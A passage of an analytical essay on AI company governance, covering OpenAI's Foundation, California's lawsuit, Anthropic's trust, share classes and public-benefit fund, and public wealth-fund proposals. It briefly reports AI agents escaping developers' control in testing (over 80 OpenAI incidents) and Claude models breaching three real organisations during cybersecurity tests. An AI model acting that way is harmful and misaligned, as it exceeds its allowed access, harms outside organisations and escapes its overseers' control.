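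These accounts identify the decision-maker only as "OpenAI", which could mean the Foundation, its committee or the company's management. Shelving the release is the closest match to the committee's explicit power, so if the committee ordered it, that would be the best evidence that the structure works. But managers had their own reasons to hold the model back, including the state's investigation and the damage another attack would do to the company's reputation. They may also have acted because they expected the committee to refuse, in which case the committee's power mattered even though nobody formally used it.

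Not For Private Gain had proposed settling such questions by having the attorneys general require a written record, made at the time, of how the committee reached each important safety decision. The memorandum does not require such records.

OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public is an even weaker test. Bracy wrote in July that the company had filed its first paperwork for an offering. The memorandum does not list going public, or its timing, among the decisions that need the Foundation's approval. The Foundation would have to approve if, for example, the offering created new shares with votes in director elections. Otherwise the PBC could delay an offering without asking the Foundation, for an ordinary reason such as a poor market, so a delay would not by itself show that the mission came first.

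In September, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board but not the PBC's. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would begin assessing its models and safeguards. The memorandum does not require such assessments.

### The campaigners' report card

A year after the restructuring, campaigners who had earlier written to Bonta about OpenAI published the OpenAI Report Card. They found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Of the Foundation's 11 directors, only Kolter and Christiano did not also sit on the PBC's board. Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline, and the campaigners suspected that the appointment was meant to improve OpenAI's image after the Hugging Face attack. The two directors who had joined in July came from banking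 and finance and sat on both boards.

Two out of 11 meets the agreement's requirement, but that requirement is weak. The campaigners' suspicion about the timing is a guess. Even if they are right, a director with relevant expertise can still ask difficult questions.

The campaigners' evidence about business interests is more worrying. They say that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally owned shares in Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the memorandum. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, also runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Such interests do not prove that a deal was bad for OpenAI. But clause 15, which requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, lets the PBC's own board decide whether a relationship could compromise a director's judgement, so the directors partly judge their own independence.

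The report card overstates some of its criticisms. The memorandum has no clause requiring the Foundation to staff and resource its safety committee properly, though the report card claims it does. The report card also says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. The Conversation found that the mission statement on OpenAI's tax form for 2024 no longer included the word "safely", but the memorandum ties the Foundation's mission to its certificate of incorporation, so the new wording does not by itself change the directors' duties. It may still indicate what the company's leaders want to emphasise.

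OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the report card. When the structure took effect, Taylor defended it as keeping "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today." He also argued that the company's success would give the Foundation more money for its mission. The Foundation planned to give away at least $1 billion in 2026, compared with about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Grants that large could do a great deal of good, but they give recipients no power to change what the PBC does.

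Not For Private Gain, as far as is known a separate group from the one behind the report card, had been more positive in November 2025. It called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's original proposal, but maintained that the restructuring was contrary to the charity's mission. The two verdicts are compatible because the memorandum was much better than a plan that would have ended the charity's control, but gave away much of the control the nonprofit had before 2025, when it could direct the whole business.

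The coalition also listed signs that would show whether OpenAI was taking the new structure seriously, and the results so far are mixed. It wanted a new independent director with relevant expertise, and Christiano fits that description. It wanted the Foundation to have its own independent chief executive, but in March 2026 the Foundation was still looking for an executive director. It also asked for the safety committee to be properly resourced. Observer's list of the Foundation's new hires that month covers grant programmes, finance and operations, with nobody listed as working for the committee. One of those hires, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, was to lead a programme on AI resilience that includes making models safer, but not deciding whether the company may release them.

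### California's investigation and lawsuit

By July 2026, California had confirmed to campaigners that it was investigating OpenAI. In September, Bonta's office announced an investigation after the Hugging Face attack, and it served a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November, it sued both the Foundation and the PBC.

The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring, and answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are OpenAI's own reports of lost control,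 not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If both figures are right, the public knew of only about a third of the incidents until the state used its legal powers.

OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Pointing to other labs does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards, though it may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue.

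The suit rests on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which the state could also use against a company that no charity controls. The memorandum may have made it easier for Bonta's office to follow OpenAI's affairs, but neither claim depends on it. The case therefore shows that a state can challenge an AI company's conduct in court, but the special promises OpenAI made in 2025 remain largely untested there.

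The fines alone are unlikely to change OpenAI's behaviour. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be

$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000.$$

A court could count many more violations, for instance by treating misleading statements to different users separately. The state's other requests could matter far more. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants a court order forcing the company to change how it tests its models. As of mid-November 2026, no court had ruled on the claims.

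## Anthropic: an independent trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, relies on an independent trust to hold it to its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single share, which lets it elect four of the company's seven directors. Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but it did not begin as a charity, so its founders could design the trust without persuading an attorney general to accept it.

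Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Using the final prospectus, Bercea calculated in *Anthropic IPO* that the company was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share, or $1.5 trillion with options and other promised shares. The listing left the trust in place but gave the seven co-founders a new share that carries a majority of the general shareholder vote.

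### The trustees

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 as a purpose trust, whose trustees pursue a stated purpose instead of looking after property for named people. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the design, describes how a special share, called Class T, would let the trust elect a gradually increasing number of directors. That number reached four in February 2026.

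The trust has places for five trustees, with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), one place was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Anthropic has said they also consult the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on how many they can serve.

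The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Their share pays no dividends and they cannot sell it, so they lose no money if Anthropic delays a profitable model. But the directors they elect can own shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder, has 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price, and that a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. Hastings is a billionaire, so neither sum is likely to sway him much.

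The trustees also advise the board and management on the benefits and risks of AI. When the trust began, Anthropic promised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* to notify them of certain actions that could significantly alter the business. A merger would presumably qualify, but it is less clear that training a more dangerous model would. Trustees who learn about such a model late can do little except replace directors.

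### Five classes of shares

Anthropic separates votes from profits by issuing five classes of shares. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* lists these classes, based on the company's registration statement.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
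| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors, and generally has no other vote | No |

A large investment in Anthropic therefore need not bring any influence over its board. Zinner reports that Amazon holds 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%, all of it in Class N. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, public investors do get votes, but Anthropic warned them that the trust and the founders may have different interests from theirs, and that neither will lose voting power as the company issues more shares.

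### Who decides in three votes

The trustees can replace three of their four directors, for example with someone more cautious, by voting their share as a block, without any other shareholder taking part. For the fourth seat, they nominate the director but need the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which adapts an Associated Press article. Zinner's reading of the prospectus also includes an extra approval for one seat.

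Head Topics adds that the founders will probably control that committee. If so, the trustees can count on three seats and the founders on three, and the deciding seat goes to someone acceptable to both. A director in that seat who started siding with the founders could stay even if every trustee wanted a replacement. The trust still has real power over the seat, since the founders cannot fill it with their own candidate either, but the trust needs the committee's cooperation to elect most of the board.

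Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuse it from having an independent nominating committee. Reuters reported that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee.

In early October 2026, before the listing, the trust had filled only three of its four seats, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on LessWrong. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If the six directors had split evenly, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote. If Anthropic has kept that rule as a public company, the founders lose little by letting the fourth seat stay empty.

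Electing one of the other three directors is up to shareholders generally. Let $F$ be 1 if Founder LLC supports a candidate and 0 if it does not, and let $c$ be the fraction of Class A votes the candidate receives. If every share votes, the candidate's percentage of the total is

$$V = 50.1F + 49.9c.$$

A candidate backed only by Founder LLC gets 50.1% of the vote, enough to win even if every Class A vote goes to someone else. A majority of the seven co-founders decides how Founder LLC votes, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders can therefore choose these three directors over the objections of the other three and all the public shareholders.

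The founders also hold part of the 49.9%. Financial Express reports that each has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares. That adds 11.2% for the seven of them, so when they agree they have 61.3% of the vote and everyone else has 38.7%.

The same arithmetic applies to a shareholder proposal. If a pension fund asked Anthropic to publish how many jobs its customers had replaced with Claude, four founders could defeat the proposal, however popular it was with other investors. The trust generally has no vote on such proposals, but the trustees could ask the directors they elect to adopt the idea anyway.

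NDTV Profit notes that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves and would have to act through the board. A majority of a full board is four votes, so they would need the votes of all three directors they can choose freely and the one they can choose only with the committee's consent.

Head Topics puts the founders' voting majority at 51%, whereas the accounts that draw most closely on the prospectus give 50.1%, but the difference would not change any result. The trust's main power is over who sits on the board. It can also block some changes to the company's structure. Under the charter in force in October, for example, nobody could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported more broadly that the trust can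 stop company decisions, but NDTV Profit's description mentions no power to order the company to hold back a model.

### How the trust can end

The original design let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and arranged for the required majority to rise as the trust gained power. Critics considered this provision a serious weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details and never showing that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

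Drawing on information from the listing, NPR reports that dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. How much protection this gives depends on which shares count towards the majority. If the founders' Class F share counts, its 50.1% is already a majority, and the seven could end the trust alone. If only Class A shares count, the founders have about 22% and would need the support of roughly 36% of the remaining shares. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees might ally against the trustees, which fits the reading that only Class A shares count but does not confirm it.

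Under either reading, a single founder can save the trust by refusing, so investors who want faster growth cannot get rid of the trustees on their own. This safeguard protects the trust much less well from the founders, who lead the company the trustees are meant to supervise. If this is now the only way to dissolve the trust, control of the failsafe has moved largely from investors to founders.

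The prospectus also covers what happens if the Class T share passes to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. Reuters reports that directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. This protection is limited, because without the trust the main safeguard would be the ordinary PBC duty, which lets directors choose profit over the mission as long as they have considered both.

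Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will also switch to staggered three-year terms. This would slow down a hostile buyer, as well as shareholders with good reason to remove directors.

### The trust and two decisions in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing models with dangerous capabilities. It dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

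The trustees had some influence at the time, since they gained the right to elect a fourth director in the same month. Anthropic's 2024 version of the policy required the board to approve changes in consultation with the trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure, the trustees could comment on the rewrite but could not veto it. Their advice does not appear to be public.

Their silence could have very different explanations. The trustees may have agreed that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful companies. They may have objected and lost, or decided that replacing directors over the issue would do more harm than good. The pledge was Anthropic's clearest promise to put safety before competition, and the trust did not preserve it, though someone who thinks unilateral pauses are futile could regard the rewrite as sound judgement.

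Anthropic did slow some of its work later in the year. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

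This is better evidence that Anthropic will accept delays than that the trust can impose them. Managers had their own good reasons to pause after such an embarrassment, including the risk of lawsuits and lost customers. As far as is known, the company has not said publicly that trustees or the directors they elected pressed for the pause. A harder test of the trust's power would be if management wanted to release a model and the trust's directors refused.

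Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found no clear answer in the prospectus about who would make that decision. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told him that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to leave it to the board. If the choice to release a model never reaches the board, the trust's majority there is of limited use. The trust had elected both people who sat on the board's safety and risk committee in the autumn, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, so they may be its best route into such decisions.

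### Lévesque's comparison of three companies

The AI Now Institute, a research group, published Lévesque's comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on the day Anthropic went public. The three companies claim similar missions, so if legal structure made a large difference, their behaviour should differ when money and mission conflict. She sets out each structure, compares what they have done, and considers how anyone could enforce their missions.

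She concludes that all three put money first because training and running large models is so expensive that the companies must keep raising funds. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic's contracts support her explanation. According to Zinner, the company has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Google and Amazon cannot vote for Anthropic's directors, but Anthropic owes each of them more than $100 billion over the coming decade. Some suppliers' contracts also govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Even a board that answered only to the trust would have to meet these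 commitments.

Lévesque's conclusion is too sweeping if it means that these companies never accept a cost for safety. Anthropic's pause in August is a counterexample, unless it made the company better off in the long run, which is hard to rule out. The comparison would be more persuasive if it separated decisions that cost the companies money from those that paid for themselves.

The three companies also influence one another. Google owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power, while Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers and staff. If Anthropic loosened its safety policy because of its rivals, its behaviour is evidence about competition as well as about its own legal form. A trust might have a larger effect if every major company in the industry had one.

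### The case for keeping investors out

The argument for the trust is that shareholders' interests can conflict with the public's. Suppose delaying a model by two months would cost Anthropic $5 billion in sales but slightly lower the risk of a disaster. Shareholders would bear nearly all of the cost, while most of the benefit would go to people who own no shares. Directors elected by shareholders would therefore have a reason to release the model early. They would have less to fear from waiting if trustees with no financial stake elected them instead.

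Anthropic also warned investors, before they bought, that its structure might lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests in the short, medium or long term. They still bought more than $80 billion of its shares in the offering, which is a good answer to the complaint that the trust treats shareholders unfairly. The purchases may also mean that investors do not expect the trust to cost them much.

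Some of the company's early reassurances suggest this. In TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, recalled that investors and clients asked during OpenAI's 2023 crisis whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not. Investors would welcome that answer, but the people a trust is supposed to protect might prefer a trust that could remove a chief executive in an extreme case.

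In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that the people guarding a company's mission may do too much, harming both the investors and the mission. Most critics fear instead that these people will give in to investors, which Fried and Reiter agree could also happen.

Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed on a board controlled by independent directors, who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the social mission. For two decades the directors settled their disagreements with Unilever in private. In 2021, they announced over Unilever's objections that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities in response, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market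 value. The following year, Unilever gave the Israeli company the permanent right to sell the ice cream, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman as a second example. By their count, only three companies have ever had such guardians, so two failures are worth taking seriously. But in both cases the guardians lost because someone else had the practical power to defeat them, and stronger guardians might have succeeded. Fried also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes, which is a reason to read the account with some care.

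Anthropic's trustees would face similar resistance, because people inside the company have a stake in its share price even if outside investors are kept away from the board. Its roughly 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares and other equity, according to NPR, so many of them could lose a lot of money from a long delay. Each co-founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but 20% of a $20 billion stake is still $4 billion.

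Replacing employees with AI could make the trust more powerful. In 2023, OpenAI's directors fired their chief executive and then reinstated him, partly because most of the staff threatened to leave. If AI systems did most of the work, a walkout would matter less, and the directors' legal authority might be enough to keep the company running under a new chief executive. The trust's votes do not depend on how many people Anthropic employs. This is a rare case in which a company needing fewer workers might make it easier to hold its managers to a public purpose, provided the founders have not dissolved the trust first.

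Fried and Reiter raise another problem that no change to the trust would fix. Insulation from investors can let directors pass up a profitable but dangerous opportunity, but a rival without guardians may take it instead. The February rewrite suggests that Anthropic worries about this.

### To whom the trustees answer

Only sitting trustees elect new trustees, and they can presumably decline to reappoint a colleague whose one-year term ends. A trustee who holds out against the others may therefore need their goodwill to keep the seat, while a group that agrees can stay indefinitely. Frazier called the choice of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped select the first trustees, which may have brought in people who share the mission but also makes their independence harder to judge.

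In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue careless trustees. A purpose trust has no named beneficiaries, so its terms have to give that power to someone else. According to the lawyers' 2023 account, Anthropic's trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. Those stockholders might sue if trustees neglected their duties, but they would be most likely to sue over decisions that had cost them money. Because the company can enforce the agreement, its managers, whom the trust is supposed to check, are in a better position to enforce it than any member of the public.

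Fried and Reiter describe guardians of this kind as "agents without principals", because they act for society but society cannot dismiss them. The description fits Anthropic's trustees, but the alternatives also have problems. Letting shareholders elect the trustees would defeat the purpose of the trust, and humanity as a whole has no way to elect them. A government could appoint some of them, but a company that sells to that government might then face political pressure over its models.

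Publishing more about the trust could make the trustees somewhat easier to judge without giving anyone control over them. In October 2026, the trust agreement was not public and the trust did not have to publish reports, according to loops. A yearly account of what the trustees had advised, and which advice Anthropic had rejected, would show whether they had opposed ending the pledge to pause. The public would still have to rely on the trustees' conscience. Someone harmed by a Claude model could sue Anthropic under ordinary law, but the trust gives them no vote or right to remove a trustee who had ignored the danger.

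## Shares held for the public: funds and dividends

The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board has no claim on the company's profits. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a fund of shares that earn profits but carry no votes. The fund is one version of the wider idea that people who lose wages to AI should receive part of the profits through shares held for them.

When the example company replaces 2,600 employees and keeps its €900 million of turnover, most of the money it used to pay them goes to its own shareholders and to the companies that supply its AI. A former employee who owns shares in those companies gets some of it back, but few people own enough for that to help much. *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 58% of American adults owned stock, much of it in retirement accounts.

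A rough calculation shows how large a public stake would have to be. Suppose wages make up 60% of national income today and everything else goes to owners. AI then lowers the wage share to $w$, while total income grows to $g$ times its old level. For wages and dividends together to match what wages alone used to pay, the public needs a fraction $s$ of owners' income:

$$s = \frac{0.6/g - w}{1-w}.$$

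If wages fall to 30% of total income and total income stays the same, the public needs 43% of owners' income to make up the loss. If total income grows by half, 14% is enough. If it doubles, the remaining wages add up to as much as before, although people who lost their jobs would still need a share of those wages. The size of the fund needed therefore depends heavily on how much growth AI brings, which nobody knows yet.

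### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

On the day Anthropic announced the plan, Sultan and Shah reported for Reuters that the company would commit 5% of its shares to a fund if stockholders approved. For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, its board could add another 2%. A limited liability company (LLC) wholly owned by Anthropic would hold the shares. The fund might give to nonprofits, pay "specific populations" directly or help workers whom AI affects, but it would not use its shares to pay for lobbying or political donations.

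Boston 25 News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits* says shareholders were to vote after the stock market listing. If this was an ordinary vote, the founders' 50.1% was enough to pass it. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relaying TechCrunch's reporting, says the fund already holds nearly 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 each. That is 5% of the 16.9 billion shares counted in Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*.

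The baseline is the offer price of $83 a share, so the first step is about $124.50. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, including options and other promised shares, so $B = 1.5$ trillion dollars is a reasonable starting point. "Every 50%" can be read in two ways. If each step adds half of the original baseline, the company reaches step $n$ at a value of $B(1 + 0.5n)$. If each step is 50% above the one before, it reaches step $n$ at $B \times 1.5^n$. The first step is $2.25 trillion under both readings, but the second is $3 trillion with fixed steps and about $3.4 trillion with compounding ones.

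The table assumes that the fund sells nothing and that each grant raises its stake by exactly two percentage points.

| Anthropic's value | Fixed steps, board grants all | Compounding steps, board grants all | Board grants nothing extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | 5%, $75 billion | 5%, $75 billion | 5%, $75 billion |
| $2.5 trillion | 7%, $175 billion | 7%, $175 billion | 5%, $125 billion |
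| $4 trillion | 11%, $440 billion | 9%, $360 billion | 5%, $200 billion |
| $10 trillion | 27%, $2.7 trillion | 13%, $1.3 trillion | 5%, $500 billion |

UA.News measures the rise against the offer price, which supports the fixed-step reading but doesn't settle the matter. The board's discretion matters more. At a value of $10 trillion, the choice of reading changes the fund by $1.4 trillion, while directors who granted nothing could keep up to $2.2 trillion out of it. When the plan came out, Anthropic had not said whether the stake would have a ceiling, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*.

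### Who decides on payments

Anthropic owns the LLC, so Anthropic's board and managers decide who gets paid, how much and when, unless the company writes rules that give those decisions to someone else. The trust and the founders choose the directors between them, and the people the fund might pay have no part in that choice. In October, Anthropic promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

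Anthropic also doesn't have to pay anyone. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, compares the LLC with a charitable foundation in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026). American law requires foundations to give away about 5% of their assets each year, which would be $4 billion for an $80 billion fund. The LLC has no minimum, and Dean says Anthropic could take all the money back. Until the fund sells or gives away a share, Anthropic's commitment is in effect only to itself.

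According to UA.News, the fund's first commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. That is 0.25% of the fund's value, and Anthropic had already pledged $200 million for this purpose before it announced the fund, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The fund is only weeks old, so it is too early to conclude much from this.

Anthropic chose an LLC because it wants to be able to support established charities and also pay groups of people directly. $80 billion is a lot of money for a charity but very little when divided among a whole country. If the fund spent $4 billion a year, it could give each American about $12, or give 200,000 people $20,000 each. The choice of recipients would therefore matter more than almost anything else about the fund, but Anthropic has published no eligibility rules. In Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs,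 AI companies are sketching plans*, Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found it too abstract to judge.

Some of the criticism was mistaken. The LLC initially holds 5% of Anthropic's equity, not the 20% that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, complained about. The 20% figure also includes shares for charities chosen by employees and the founders' pledges to give away most of their wealth, and different people control each part. The investor Vijar Kohli claimed that whoever runs the fund would gain voting power, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO: Musk Wants AI Firm To Hand Shares Directly To Public*. But thezvi found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the fund holds Class N shares, which have no general vote. The shares regain their votes when the fund sells them, so a large sale would dilute the votes of other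 Class A shareholders, but not the founders' 50.1%.

### What happened to Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents, including children, a yearly dividend since 1982. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and certain other mineral income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may use the principal only for investments. The dividend comes from an ordinary statute, with a formula based on the fund's earnings over five years, and the amendment does not guarantee it.

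In 2016, after falling oil prices left a large hole in the budget, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money set aside for dividends. Each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the statute required the state to pay the full amount.

In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs because the state constitution bars reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance. The 1976 amendment had made an exception for money going into the Permanent Fund, but the court held that the exception did not cover dividends paid out of it. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend every year like any other spending, and the governor can veto it.

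Since then, lawmakers have set the amount each year without treating the formula as binding, though it is still in the statute. Residents got $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2022 and 2024 figures include extra payments to help with energy costs. In 2018, the state also began using the fund's earnings to pay for public services, so a larger dividend now leaves less for schools.

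Alaskans could oppose the cuts through elections. Mike Dunleavy promised to restore full dividends and won the governorship in 2018, after Walker had dropped out of the race. But a governor cannot make the legislature approve the money, and the cuts continued. They may partly reflect what voters wanted, because many also value public services and the absence of a state income tax. Either way, residents who had planned around the formula had no legal claim to the money that was cut.

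Anthropic's fund protects its beneficiaries less than Alaska's does. Alaska's constitution stops politicians from spending the principal, and the people who receive the dividend can vote against politicians who cut it. Anthropic can apparently withdraw its fund's principal, and if its directors ended payments to laid-off workers, those workers could not vote against them.

*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) is the best study of how the dividend affects work. They combined data from other states into a "synthetic Alaska" that closely resembled the real one before 1982, then compared the two after payments began. They found no clear effect on the share of people with a job, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%. They suggest that some people worked less because they had more money, but that residents' extra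 spending created enough local jobs to offset this.

This is good evidence that a modest payment doesn't make people stop working. It is weaker evidence about a payment large enough to live on, which Alaska's has never been. The explanation also depends on businesses hiring people when customers spend more. If those businesses could use AI instead, the spending might create few jobs.

### Proposals for public stakes

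The American proposals differ more in who would hold the votes than in how much they would pay.

| Proposal | What people would receive | Who would hold the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Trump Accounts (law passed in 2025) | $1,000 in the stock market for each child born from 2025 to 2028 | Normally the managers of the funds |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (April 2026) | A stake in growth from AI for every citizen | Normally whoever manages the fund |
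| President Trump's idea of public stakes (June 2026) | Part of the value of AI companies, with 1% to 5% under discussion | Undecided |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill (June 2026) | More than $1,000 a year | A commission of seven |
| Elon Musk's gift (October 2026) | One SpaceX share for each American child | Probably a parent or other custodian, if the share carries a vote |
| Innovation Accounts (October 2026) | $1,000 to $5,000 in a technology index | Normally the private asset manager |

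Only Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act makes control a main purpose. AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales would hand over half their stock as a one-time tax (Associated Press, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026). Sanders expects this to create a fund of nearly $7 trillion. A yearly dividend of 5% would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block decisions that harm the public.

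Owning half of a company's stock does not always bring half the votes. If the tax took half of Anthropic's ordinary shares and left its founders' special share alone, the founders would still have 50.1% of the general vote. The law would have to override such arrangements to give the commission the power Sanders wants. Shareholders also rarely vote on matters such as whether to use AI to screen job applicants. Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check* describes a broader power to block harmful decisions, which could matter more than the shares.

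A citizen who disliked the commission's choices would have to wait for an election, and a president friendly to the AI industry could nominate friendly commissioners. Sanders replies that this is still better than leaving the power with a few billionaires. He also claims that the public cannot lose money even if AI shares crash. The government would not have paid for the shares, but a 5% dividend would halve if their value did. Pension savers who already own AI shares would also bear part of the tax.

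OpenAI and Trump have been much less specific. Mint's *Trump's AI wealth plan* traces the idea partly to Sam Altman, who spent about a year promoting it to officials and members of Congress. A government can own shares without gaining much influence. When the United States agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and would, with limited exceptions, vote as Intel's board recommended. If AI companies offered stakes on similar terms, the public would get money, but the government would usually vote with management.

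Musk made his offer after recommending that Anthropic give its shares directly to the public. Direct ownership has the advantage that the giver cannot easily take the shares back. But one SpaceX share was worth about $150, and one vote among billions gives its holder no practical influence. Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, told Marketplace that the gift would be worth roughly $10 billion and could save Musk about $7 billion in tax if he made it through a charity.

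Cannon, a technology investor who once advised the Obama White House, proposed Innovation Accounts. A private manager would invest the money in them under government oversight, and people could withdraw their gains every couple of years. Giving $1,000 to every adult would cost about $270 billion. She suggests starting with philanthropic money and one million accounts of $5,000 each, which would cost $5 billion.

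Her example of the possible gains is optimistic. The Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, returned 21% a year over the past decade. At that rate, $1,000 would grow to $6,727 in ten years, compared with $1,967 at 7% a year. Cannon acknowledges that past returns may not continue and that even the larger gain would not replace a lost job.

She also considers limiting the accounts to workers in industries where unemployment reaches 1.5 times its average for the previous ten years. This would direct money to people who need it, but it could fail if unemployment stayed high. If unemployment in an industry doubled from 4% to 8% and stayed there, the ten-year average would rise, and after a little over three years 8% would be less than 1.5 times that average. People who lost their jobs later would get nothing. Young people who never found a first job would have no industry to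 qualify through.

### Income that needs no job, and no permission

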